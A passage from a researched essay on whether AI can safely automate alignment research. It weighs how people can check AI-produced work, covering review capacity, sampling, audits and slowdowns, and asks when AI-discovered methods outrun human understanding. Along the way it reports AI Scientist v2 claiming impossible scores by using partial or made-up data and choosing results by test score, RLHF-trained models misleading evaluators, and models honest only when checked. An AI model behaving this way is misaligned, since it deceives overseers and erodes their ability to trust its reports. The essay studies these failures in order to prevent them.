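Bowkis and colleagues argue that science can progress even when researchers' judgement is unreliable, because researchers try many hypotheses, build on some of them, and discover that others don't work. Physicists eventually abandoned the aether in this way and went on to develop general relativity and quantum mechanics.

This process works well in physics, where hypotheses are often easy to test, and less well in psychology, where they are hard to confirm with much confidence. Even with this process, a field can become less reliable over time. Bowkis and colleagues think that alignment research could be mostly right or mostly wrong at a given moment without anyone being able to tell which.

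A further problem is that the most informative alignment experiment is also the most dangerous. Charlie Griffin explained this in a note for his colleagues on the AI Security Institute's alignment team, *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), which Bowkis and colleagues cite. Researchers often have to choose between direct feedback and safe feedback. For example, giving a new drug to a patient directly tests whether it works, but the patient may die, while testing it on cells in a dish is safe, but a drug that works there may not work in a person.

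Developers who want to make AI more productive have many options between these extremes. Griffin gives the example of training an AI to make money. Developers could start with a virtual trading account, move to a real one, and finally let the AI try to raise a company's value by any legal means. Each stage gives more direct feedback and carries more financial and legal risk, but a company can survive a few failures. Even vague tasks eventually affect something measurable. For example, it is hard to judge whether a research idea is good, but a good one should sooner or later improve a benchmark score.

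Alignment may not have such a gradual path. Nobody can deploy a misaligned superintelligence, watch the catastrophe and then correct the training. The safe alternatives are proxies, which Griffin is also suspicious of, especially if they only test whether something looks like good alignment research to human evaluators. He claims only that alignment might lack feedback that is both fairly safe and fairly direct. He thinks this depends on how much researchers can learn about superhuman systems from current ones, and on how smoothly AI develops from one to the other.

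Bowkis and colleagues conclude more firmly that agents have to perform the tasks behind an assessment reliably from the start, since nobody can count on discovering a mistaken assessment in time. Human approval isn't enough to train agents this reliable, because on these tasks approval doesn't show that the work is correct. The researchers see possible remedies but consider none of them ready.

### Where critics disagree

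One reply is that human researchers have the same problems. A commenter on Griffin's note observed that they also find alignment difficult without a measurable goal, and physicists' belief in the aether shows that human errors can be correlated across a whole field. Bowkis and colleagues agree that errors would arise whoever did the research. The reply weakens the claim that AI makes errors harder to spot, but it doesn't make a mistaken deployment any less likely. A developer who rejected automated research and relied on people alone could reach an equally mistaken assessment.

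Pfau defended the comparison in his exchange with Leike, arguing that science is trustworthy mainly because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, and much less because individual researchers have good judgement. If one model, or a few closely related ones, did most of the research, the field would lose that protection. So the comparison depends partly on how varied the agents are and how many independent human groups remain. The comparison would look worse for AI if a single company's model replaced many laboratories than if it worked alongside them.

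In another reply, a commenter on the paper accepted that AI research will contain undetected errors but argued that people would not trust it too much, because people who delegate work usually allow for the chance that it is poor. They would know that some AI research was slop without knowing which, so they would give all of it less weight. Millions of AI papers might then persuade them no more than thousands of human papers would. The main harm would be wasted effort, and people would stay closer to the views they started with.

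This is probably the most important objection, because it means undetected errors need not lead to an overconfident assessment. In the example of the ten papers, a cautious assessor who allowed for a shared mistake would report a risk of 17% rather than 0.1%. Nobody should deploy a powerful system with a risk that high, so the developers would know they hadn't solved the problem.

But the objection relies on people discounting the research by about the right amount. An assessor who thought there was a 1% chance of a shared mistake, when 20% was reasonable, would put the risk of scheming at about 1%. Staying close to earlier views is a safeguard only if those views were cautious, and the commenter acknowledges that people may interpret poor evidence as confirming what they already think. A company that had spent billions on a model and already believed it was safe might need little evidence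 from the research to go ahead.

Leike replied to Pfau that most of the small judgement calls in research don't matter much. This weakens a different step in the argument, the claim that unreliable judgement leads to serious errors in the results. But the file name in the scheming test is one of those small decisions, and it could invalidate the whole experiment. Leike's reply also doesn't help with the few large judgements, such as how much we can learn about a powerful model from a result on a small one.

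Some critics question whether so many of the tasks are hard to supervise. Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that people evaluate empirical science fairly well, and that much alignment research is empirical. A commenter who tests physical AI systems for a living suggested a more specific approach from that field. Engineers there list the kinds of situation that matter, measure how many their tests have covered, and keep looking for kinds they have missed, rather than relying on one overall judgement that a system is safe. Once they find a failure, they can often turn it into a routine check.

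This could make parts of a safety assessment much more precise. Reviewers of the honesty study, for example, would have had to ask which kinds of honesty the test covered, and might have noticed that it left out the model's reports about its own work. But the commenter acknowledged that the method can't prove the list is complete, doesn't show how to combine correlated evidence, and doesn't establish that a proxy is relevant to alignment. It also works less well if a system behaves differently because someone is measuring it.

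The remaining dispute is about trial and error. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left his AI safety job because he thinks current methods will be enough: "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He doesn't expect any new model to gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, because models are expensive to build, improve relatively slowly during training, and have so far progressed very smoothly. This fits Leike's hope that safeguards can improve along with the models. A reply to Griffin's note added that the gaps between models have shrunk as companies release them more often.

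If they are right, an overoptimistic assessment need not lead to catastrophe. A slightly misaligned model would cause some harm, and developers would find out what they had missed and correct their methods before the next model. This argument is convincing for many faults, and it weakens the claim that feedback will come too late.

It works less well for a fault that appears only when people can't follow the work, which is the case that worried Hubinger. For example, a model that is honest only about work people can verify would seem honest until it did work they couldn't verify, when the failure is also hardest to see. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* similarly predicts that, with training on human feedback, overseers may get no warning before a catastrophic error.

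*all technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* argues that every technical plan has this weakness, because researchers have to develop their solutions without some critical feedback and hope they will still work later. It recommends making the steps much smaller, which Leike and Bowkis et al. could both accept. The size of a step depends on how much more capable each model is than the last and on how long developers spend with one model before they build the next. If automated research cuts that time from a year to a month, a fault that takes six months of use to appear will go unnoticed through several generations.

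## How well, and how fast, can people check research done by AI?

If developers can't wait for a fault to appear in use, they have to find it by checking the research. Their success depends on how many errors a careful reviewer catches and how much research they can check in a week. Most of the evidence on both comes from general machine-learning research and software engineering, and little comes from alignment.

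### Two rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had an AI agent's research reviewed by people unusually well qualified to judge it. They took a central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS but not yet published. They gave each question to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed what the agent wrote.

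One question was whether developers can separate a model's personality into traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other was how to raise an alarm when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed machines, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

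On the personality paper, the reviewer thought the agent had hand-picked its five traits and suspected that its main measure was circular. The agent had trained a model on text typical of a trait and then counted how many words typical of that trait the model used, so the model could score well just by picking up the vocabulary.

The agent working on the alarm tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the agent's paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. He knew from his own research that the signals the agent tried don't work, so that part of the result was probably right. A reviewer who only reran the experiments could have got the same numbers and missed the faulty inference.

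Both reviewers also found the papers hard to read, even though Kirgis and colleagues had told the agents to rewrite them more accessibly. The personality paper had so many hedges that it was often unclear what the agent had done.

AI reviewers had already raised many of the same objections while the agents were working. But the reviewers listed the serious problems alongside minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Since both papers were bad, nobody can tell whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

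Kirgis and colleagues say that grading in this depth takes experts days, which is why they studied only two papers. The reviewers had already spent months on the same questions. Few people who oversee automated research will be that well prepared, and conference reviewers often have only a few hours. In the NeurIPS experiments that Leike cites as evidence that papers are easy to judge, a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers the first accepted.

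These two cases show that well-prepared experts can recognise poor research, and that research can be poor for reasons no benchmark score would reveal. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the alarm question had many of the same faults. The cases don't show how often experts miss errors, because both papers were plainly weak and nobody knew in advance what was wrong with them. A harder test would be a respectable paper with a hidden flaw. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question.

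### The paper and the records behind it

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for hidden flaws in the work of Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that take research from an idea to a finished paper. They tested the systems on sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, a task they invented so that the systems couldn't have seen it before.

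In one experiment, researchers made 20% or 30% of the test labels wrong at random, so a legitimate score could hardly exceed 80% or 70%, respectively. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs. In those runs it had often used only part of the data or made up its own, and the finished paper sometimes didn't mention this.

Another experiment tested how the systems choose which results to report. Luo and colleagues gave the selection mechanism five candidate results and swapped their test scores, so that the candidate with the worst results in training and validation had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 picked that candidate 49% of the time after the swap and never before it. Choosing a method by its test score inflates the score, but someone who reads only the paper sees only the chosen method.

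Luo and colleagues then tested whether a checker could find such flaws. They assembled 200 projects for each of four flaws: choosing unsuitable benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing metrics, and reporting only the best test results. Half the projects had the flaw. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged each project first from the paper alone, then from the paper, logs and code.

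| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 51% | 74% |
| Flawed projects caught | 47% | 78% |
| Sound projects wrongly flagged | 44% | 30% |

With only the paper, the checker did about as well as chance. The records helped most with leaked test data, where accuracy rose from about 46% to 80%.

The checker was a 2025 AI model, so these figures don't measure how well people would do. Luo and colleagues also planted some flaws by hand, and those may have been easier or harder to find than natural ones. Having the records should still help people, because they can't find in a paper what its author left out. But logs and code take much longer to read than a paper, so the more accurate check is also slower.

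A checker with a 74% success rate still leaves people with many projects to investigate. If 50 out of 1,000 projects had a flaw, a checker with the rates in the table would catch 39 of them, miss 11, and wrongly flag 285 sound projects. People would then have to investigate 324 projects, almost nine in ten of them false alarms.

### Training on approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) gives another reason not to rely on how convincing a result looks. It found that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's ratings, taught models to persuade human evaluators even when the models were wrong.

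The researchers also tried rewarding models only when their answer to a question was right or their program passed every test. Correctness improved, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the reward didn't depend on how well the models explained their answers, so evaluators often said they were unsure.

Training a model on people's approval can therefore make its wrong answers harder to reject, and training it on correctness can produce right answers that people are unable to confirm. The study used models that are now old and questions with known answers, so it doesn't show how often people would approve wrong results from a current AI system doing research. But developers who train on correctness alone shouldn't expect work that is easy to check, and a reviewer could spend days on a correct result and still not know whether to accept it.

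### What happened when output doubled

The most detailed evidence on what people do when they have too much to check comes from software. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted their pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before merging them into the product.

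The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as much to review. Human review thinned out, and automated review grew:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
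| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests was growing. Of every 100 pull requests at the start, about 11 had no human review. By the end, there were 310 for every original 100, and about 99 of those had no human review, nine times as many as at the start. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without commenting roughly doubled.

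Pull requests written with AI took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than pull requests of similar size that the same developer wrote without AI in the same month. They drew slightly more comments but no more rounds of revision, which He and colleagues interpret as reviewers engaging more with the work. Part of the extra time may also be due to complexity that size doesn't capture.

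The usual signs of quality hardly changed. Developers merged pull requests at about the same rate as before, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. If reviewers approve nearly everything, the merge rate stays high even when the code is bad, and developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem.

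Open-source projects show a similar decline in attention. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied code from 224 organisations that work on AI. By mid-2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024 on pull requests with signs of AI use, and 46% as many on those without. People still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without detected AI use, but less closely.

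*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests made by people working with AI closed without explicit review. They also closed faster than other pull requests, in contrast to the delay at the software company. AI-written work can evidently either slow reviewers down or go unreviewed, depending on whether anyone insists on a review.

The leading AI companies show signs of the same thing. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as writing, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI understood it less well and were worse at debugging. If that happens in research too, people who delegate the work could become worse at checking it just as they have more to check.

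Code review is an imperfect guide to research review, though. The company's record looks reassuring partly because failed tests and customer complaints often expose broken code. A wrong conclusion about whether a model is honest may cause no visible trouble until the model is in use. Research can also take longer to check. The median pull request at the company had 61 changed lines at the end of the study, while a reviewer of research may have to follow an experiment, its logs and the argument built on them. However, a research team can ignore most of its results and check only those it wants to use, whereas a company wants to merge most of the code its developers write.

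### How much could a team read?

The share of AI research that people can check falls quickly as AI produces more. If ten people each spend 24 hours a week reviewing it, and a full check takes 12 hours, which is what Leike allowed for four conference reviews of one paper, together they can check 20 results a week.

Share checked in full = (reviewers × hours each per week) / (hours per result × results per week)

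| Results per week | Share checked in full | Time for each if people look at all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 12 hours |
| 40 | 50% | 6 hours |
| 200 | 10% | 72 minutes |
| 2,000 | 1% | 7 minutes |

Twelve hours is probably too little time to check a result that a deployment decision depends on. If a full check takes three eight-hour days, the team can check only ten results a week, and every share in the table halves.

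Hiring more reviewers helps only if their number grows as fast as the output. At the software company, the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times while output grew 3.1 times. If the same happened here, 15 people would face 62 results a week and could check 30 of them, or 48%. This is close to what happened at the company, where the share of pull requests with a written human comment fell to 54% of its earlier level.

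Automated alignment research can already produce more than a small team could read. The agents in Anthropic's August study produced 1,601 methods. If each method took 12 hours to check, ten people would need about 80 weeks to check them all. Chen and colleagues could handle that many because benchmarks ranked the methods and AI monitors searched the records for cheating.

### What a random sample would catch

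One way to cope is to check a random sample. If a share p of the results is flawed and people check n of them, the chance of finding at least one flawed result is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

How much people learn from checking a sample of results hardly depends on the total number of results, provided the sample is a small part of it. Twenty checks are about as informative for a batch of 2,000 as for a batch of 200, so sampling can keep up with growing output in a way that full review can't.

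| Share of results that are flawed | Chance that 20 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 99.7% | 9 |
| 10% | 88% | 22 |
| 5% | 64% | 45 |
| 1% | 18% | 230 |

If a tenth of the research were flawed, the team of ten would soon discover it. But if only one of the week's 2,000 results had a serious flaw, the team's 20 checks would have a 1% chance of including it. Even if all 20 checks found no flaws, the usual 95% confidence level would still allow for up to 14% of the week's results, or about 280, to be flawed.

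The table assumes that reviewers recognise every flaw they come across. If they miss half, their chance of finding at least one flaw in 20 checks, when 5% of results are flawed, falls from 64% to 40%. If they all have the same blind spot, even checking every result won't reveal the flaws they can't see. On tasks that are hard to supervise, sampling can therefore make the error rate look reassuringly low, because it leaves out the errors people are worst at seeing.

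Random sampling also gives a minor experiment the same chance of being checked as a result that the whole safety assessment depends on. Checking the most important results in full and sampling the rest would make more sense, but this works only if people know which results are important. Bodkin and colleagues recommend a similar mixture for their audits, choosing some items at random and others based on importance or on signs that nobody has looked closely.

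### Slowing research to the speed of checking

Another response is to let AI research advance only as fast as people can check it. In the example above, agents that could produce 2,000 results a week would have to stop at 20.

A less restrictive rule would let agents run any number of experiments, but nobody could use a result in training the next model or in a safety assessment until people had checked it. Something would still have to select the 20 results that people read. If the agents selected them, Wentworth's objection to searching for convincing proposals would apply too.

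Bodkin and colleagues want to make human understanding a condition of going ahead. Under their proposal, independent auditors would pick a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a company trains its models, and question the people responsible for it in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. They would get little notice and couldn't use AI to answer. Together, they would have to explain the design, how the code works and why they made the main decisions, and show that they know the results reasonably well. They wouldn't have to explain why a model behaves as it does, since nobody in the field can do that reliably.

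If they failed, the company would have to stop developing that piece of work and pause any release that depended on it until they understood it. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's right to release anything. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of a company's work would fail an audit, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. They also expect people to be more careful if they might be audited, and cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more thoroughly.

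The proposal addresses one cause of undetected error, the lack of proper scrutiny, but it doesn't test whether the work is right. The agent's paper on the alarm could have passed if its human supervisor understood every experiment and made the same mistaken inference. Nineteenth-century physicists could likewise have explained the aether very well, though it doesn't exist. The audits are also untried, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that their grading rules are immature and that few organisations are qualified to conduct the audits.

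Other proposals would slow development without testing anyone's understanding. Bodkin and colleagues describe two from 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in a September essay that developers pace their work by capability checkpoints. Lifland and others proposed limiting the computing power that companies use for capabilities research and making them wait before using a new model for AI research and development.

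A delay would give people time to study one model before its successor starts producing research. But a single pause can't fix a lasting mismatch in speed. If agents produce 40 results a week and people can check 20, 520 results will be waiting after half a year. Clearing them would take another half-year with no new results. To keep the backlog from returning, the company would have to permanently halve the agents' output, double its reviewing capacity, or accept that half the results will never be used.

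A company that waits for its reviewers may fall behind competitors that don't, and Bodkin and colleagues accept that this could lead companies to weaken their audits over time. They think the strongest protection would be outside requirements on all competing companies. Auditors might also be too lenient with a company that pays them or controls their access. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, which would make audits like these practical, but neither has agreed to have its staff's understanding tested.

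It is also hard to say exactly when research should slow down. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated AI research and development as a serious or primary risk. Some nevertheless doubted that anyone could draw an effective red line. One said that the more concrete a line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger it is meant to prevent. A limit based on reviewing capacity has this weakness too, because a company could satisfy it by making its reviews shorter. In the table's example, a team could spend seven minutes on each of the 2,000 results and claim to have reviewed them all.

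Slowing only alignment research could make matters worse. If work on making models more capable continued at full speed, developers would have fewer checked safety results for each new generation of models. Limits on computing power for capabilities research avoid this problem because they slow the growth in what people need to check, while letting alignment researchers work as fast as they reliably can.

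## When is an AI-discovered method beyond human understanding?

Slowing research down gives reviewers more time, but more time helps only if they could eventually understand the work. Anthropic's warning about an alien science was that one day they might not. There are at least four reasons why people might struggle with a method that an AI has discovered, and some are much more worrying than others:

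1. The method is new, but people can easily follow it once they see it. An example is a proof that takes an unexpected route and fits on one page.
2. Every step is clear, but there are too many steps for anyone to take in. A correct proof could consist of 50,000 pages of school algebra.
3. The method depends on concepts that people lack. A chess program might choose a move because of a feature of the position that no player has ever noticed.
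4. The method rests on patterns that a system has learned from data, and no argument comes with it. A network might reliably pick out which training runs will go wrong, although nobody can say how.

Bowkis and colleagues warn of arguments that people can't evaluate because the arguments rely on concepts alien to human ones, or on unstated rules of thumb that a system has learned from vast amounts of data. They treat the volume of AI research and the "alien mistakes" that no person would make as separate problems. They say that methods for aligning superintelligence may rely on such arguments, but they don't claim that today's methods do.

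### A one-page proof and a very long check

In 1966, the mathematician Paul Erdős and two colleagues posed a conjecture, now known as Erdős problem 1196, about primitive sets. A set of whole numbers is primitive if no member divides another, as with 6, 10 and 15. The conjecture concerns the sum of 1/(a ln a) over every member a of the set, where ln is the natural logarithm. For 6, 10 and 15, the sum is about 0.16. The conjecture states that if all the members of a primitive set, finite or infinite, lie above some threshold, the sum can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to zero as the threshold rises.

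Jared Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford University, had come closest to proving this. His 2023 bound was still about 40% above the conjectured limit, according to heise online's *Creative solution*. OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 Pro then found a proof that takes less than a page. The magazine Physics World reports that language models' earlier solutions to Erdős problems had used standard techniques, but that this one did not use the starting point human mathematicians had adopted from Erdős.

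The argument can be pictured as a random walk that starts from a huge number and repeatedly divides by a randomly chosen factor. Every number the walk reaches divides all the earlier ones, so the walk can reach at most one member of a primitive set. The chances of reaching its members therefore add up to at most 1. With the right odds for picking each factor, the chance of reaching a large number a is close to 1/(a ln a), which gives the conjectured limit.

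Lichtman called the result a "Book Proof", after Erdős's idea of a book in which God keeps the most elegant proof of every theorem. He, Terence Tao and others soon turned the argument into a general method and used it to prove another conjecture from 1966. Experts had missed the idea for decades but could appreciate it as soon as they saw it. A method can therefore surprise everyone in a field without being hard to understand.

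Other results are clear in every detail, but a reader learns very little from them. Computers constantly multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers, and the usual way to multiply two 4×4 grids takes 64 multiplications. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (2022) describes a system that searches for methods with fewer multiplications by playing a single-player game. The game starts with a block of numbers that represents the calculation. Each move subtracts a simple piece that corresponds to one multiplication, and loses the system a point. If the system reduces the block to zeros, its moves must add up to the original calculation, so they form a correct algorithm.

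For 4×4 grids, the block has 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 entries. A person checking a 50-multiplication algorithm by hand would have to confirm that 50 small products add up to the right number for each entry, which means working out about 200,000 easy products. She would then know that the algorithm works, but she might still have no idea why 50 multiplications are enough. A computer can do this checking, so length alone is often manageable when the steps are this exact.

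Alignment research rarely has such exact steps, and the agents that Chen and colleagues ran in August produced far more methods than a person could check by rerunning them.

### What the August agents came up with

To keep those methods understandable, Chen and colleagues made each agent write a short paper before it trained a model. The paper had to explain the idea, cite at least five earlier works, and describe the training objective, the data and the settings. It contained no results, so an agent couldn't invent a justification afterwards. An AI monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the two differed in any important way or if the paper left out a detail needed to repeat the work.

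Most of the 1,601 papers describe refinements of published techniques. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods followed a single earlier paper, and for power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one of two answers. On two failures, the agents changed their main technique partway through to one that scored better, but it was also a standard technique. When Chen and colleagues gave the five agents on a team five different human ideas for preventing jailbreaks, the agents explored more widely at first, then drifted towards the same family of methods within about 20 attempts.

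Some of the methods sound stranger than they are. The best one for deception is called "Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing". Part of its training data consists of paired passages for the model to continue, identical except that one contains a false statement and the other a true one. For example, one says the capital of Australia is Sydney, and the other says it is Canberra. Training teaches the model to correct the false passage and go along with the true one, so it can't succeed by contradicting everything it reads. The idea is clever, but a reader doesn't need any new concepts to see why it might work.

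The methods became more complex over a run. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the complexity of each paper from 1 to 100. On this scale, one standard training step would get at most 15, and a pipeline with six or more interacting parts would get over 80. The ratings rose over time for all ten failures. More complex methods also scored better on the benchmarks, but mainly because later methods were both more complex and better. When Chen and colleagues compared methods from the same stage of a run, the link between complexity and score weakened or reversed. This suggests that people could insist on simpler methods without losing much performance, although confirming this would take a direct experiment.

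Chen and colleagues also tested whether agents could find more novel methods. In two extra runs, an agent could train a method only if an AI judge with web access rated its novelty above 60 out of 100, based on how much it would surprise a researcher who knew the literature. This raised the novelty score of the winning method from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human ideas scored 36 and 41.

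On the benchmarks, the novel methods did better than the ordinary ones for sycophancy and about as well for power seeking. But in the behavioural audits, the novel method for power seeking was much safer than the ordinary one, while the novel method for sycophancy was worse than the ordinary one and hardly improved on the untrained model. There was only one filtered run for each failure, so we can't conclude much about whether novelty helps in general. The results do show that a novel method can do well on the benchmarks and still be poor, which is a reason to understand a method before using it.

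For now, people can follow the methods that automated alignment researchers invent, partly because of the set-up. The agents began with a survey of published work, had half an hour of training time per method, and couldn't train anything without a readable paper. But people can understand a method without understanding the model it produces. For example, about a quarter of the methods used activation steering, which pushes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction. A paper can explain how to calculate a direction that makes the model less sycophantic, but the direction itself is a long list of numbers.

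### A learning rule without a formula

DeepMind has produced a method in which the recipe itself is a list of numbers. It is a rule for reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which an agent learns by trial and error. After the agent acts, an update rule determines how the agent should change. People normally write such rules as equations. One standard rule, temporal-difference learning, corrects the agent's forecast of how many points it will win:

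New forecast = old forecast + step size × (points just won + next forecast − old forecast)

Suppose an agent expects to win 10 more points. It makes a move, wins 4 points and now expects 8 more. That makes 12, which is 2 more than it forecast. With a step size of 0.1, it raises its forecast for the earlier position from 10 to 10.2. Anyone who reads the equation can see what the rule does and argue about whether it makes sense.

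*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) described it as an open question whether automated methods could find alternatives to ideas as basic as this one. In 2025, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues published a machine-discovered rule, DiscoRL, in *Nature*.

The researchers replaced the equation with a neural network that receives an agent's predictions and rewards and determines how the agent changes. The network started with random settings, so the rule was random too. They gave the same network to a large population of agents, each in its own environment, estimated how well the agents performed, and calculated how to adjust the network so that the agents would do better. They repeated this until they had a fast and effective rule.

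The agents also made some predictions that the researchers had given no meaning. In an ordinary algorithm, a person decides what a prediction stands for, such as the expected score. Here the network could use these extra predictions in any way that helped the agents learn.

Oh and colleagues discovered a first version of the rule on 57 Atari games, then tested it unchanged on two collections of environments they hadn't used to discover it. For a second version, they added those collections to the training. They tested both versions on three more games, including NetHack, a complicated dungeon game. They report that the rule matched or beat the best existing algorithms on several difficult benchmarks. It could also train agents much larger than the ones they had used to discover it, and it improved as they added more varied environments.

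The researchers could explain part of what the rule had learned. Some of the extra predictions anticipate events a moderate distance ahead, such as a large reward, or how undecided the agent will be about what to do. This shows what kind of information the rule uses, but it falls well short of an argument that the rule will work in a new setting. The main evidence for that is still how well the rule performs when people try it. Oh and colleagues have published the network's settings, so anyone can read every number in the rule, but reading them doesn't provide the kind of explanation that the equation does.

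DiscoRL is hard to interpret largely because its designers chose a network instead of simple equations. They did so because a network can be much more flexible. The matrix system also used learning, but it had to express its discovery as an explicit algorithm. Researchers have only begun to study how much worse a more readable rule would perform. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a severe lack of comparisons between the different ways of learning such algorithms from data.

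A similar rule for training honest models would be harder for people to check than DiscoRL. In a game, the score on an unfamiliar level is very close to what the designers care about, so high scores are good evidence that the rule works. Tests of honesty are only proxies, and without an argument for why the rule works, people would have no other evidence to examine.

### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

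If a method relies on concepts that people lack, people might be able to learn those concepts. Researchers have tested this in chess with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became far stronger than any human player by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's network for knowledge that people don't have and tried to teach it to four of the world's top grandmasters.

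They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. When AlphaZero considers a position, it explores many possible continuations. Schut and colleagues took the one it preferred and a worse one, and looked for a direction v that satisfies

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each point along the two lines of play. Here z⁺ is the network's activity on the preferred line and z⁻ is its activity on the worse one. In other words, the preferred line contains at least as much of the concept at every point. (They reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something.) They also favoured sparse directions, which use as little of the network as possible, so that each would represent a single idea.

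The researchers filtered the list twice. To check that a concept was teachable, they trained another AI on examples of it and tested whether that AI got better at playing such positions. To check that it was new, they tested whether they could reconstruct it more accurately from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than from its activity on human games. The second filter removed 27% of the concepts that had passed the first.

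The grandmasters first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts each. Then they studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and finally they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues report the results as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
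|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

All four grandmasters improved, and together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. Luck alone would be fairly unlikely to produce that gain if the two sets of puzzles were equally hard. But Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty varied, and no comparison group solved both sets without the lesson in between. The fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. However, the scores may understate what the players learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one. The peer-reviewed version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), is a little more cautious and says the results "suggest" an improvement.

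The players' comments are at least as informative as the scores. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move by the opponent, then retreated to the same square. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king just enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster called the move "clever" and explained in his own terms what it achieved. He had solved none of the first four puzzles on that concept, and he solved two of the next four.

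Schut and colleagues point out that provoking a weakness is an old idea in chess. They suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mostly in how it connects concepts with positions, because it lacks human habits about which ideas apply where. If so, the grandmasters were learning new uses for familiar ideas. That is encouraging, but learning something with no human counterpart would be a harder test. Learning was also easier because the researchers had discarded the concepts that another AI couldn't learn, and because the grandmasters were among the best players in the world. Experts can therefore probably learn some of what only a machine has discovered, but the study doesn't show how much of the rest they could learn.

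The study measured agreement with AlphaZero, which makes sense because AlphaZero wins its games. In alignment, if an AI taught researchers a new but wrong concept for judging whether models are honest, they might learn it just as well and agree with the AI more often afterwards. They would need a separate reason to think the AI was right. Reviewers would also find the concept hard to debate, because concepts like these may have no definition. Schut and colleagues taught theirs through examples, and found it difficult even to name them without oversimplifying.

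### Does the difficulty grow with capability?

Bowkis and colleagues expect alignment research to become harder to supervise as agents become more capable, since better agents can design more elaborate experiments. They also expect safety assessments to drift towards concepts and structures that people don't recognise. This is plausible, but so far more capable systems haven't always produced results that are harder to understand. GPT-5.4 Pro is a far more general system than DiscoRL, which only trains agents, yet its proof is much easier to understand than DiscoRL is.

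AlphaZero also shows that a system can be superhuman without being completely alien. It was trained without human games, yet McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the network's internal activity. AlphaZero seems to have learned much of what human players already knew, along with something new.

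The output people asked of each system explains the differences better. The matrix system had to output an algorithm, and Chen and colleagues' agents had to write a paper that a person could follow. A mathematical proof is by nature an argument that others can check. DiscoRL's designers did not require it to explain anything and judged it only by how well the agents learned.

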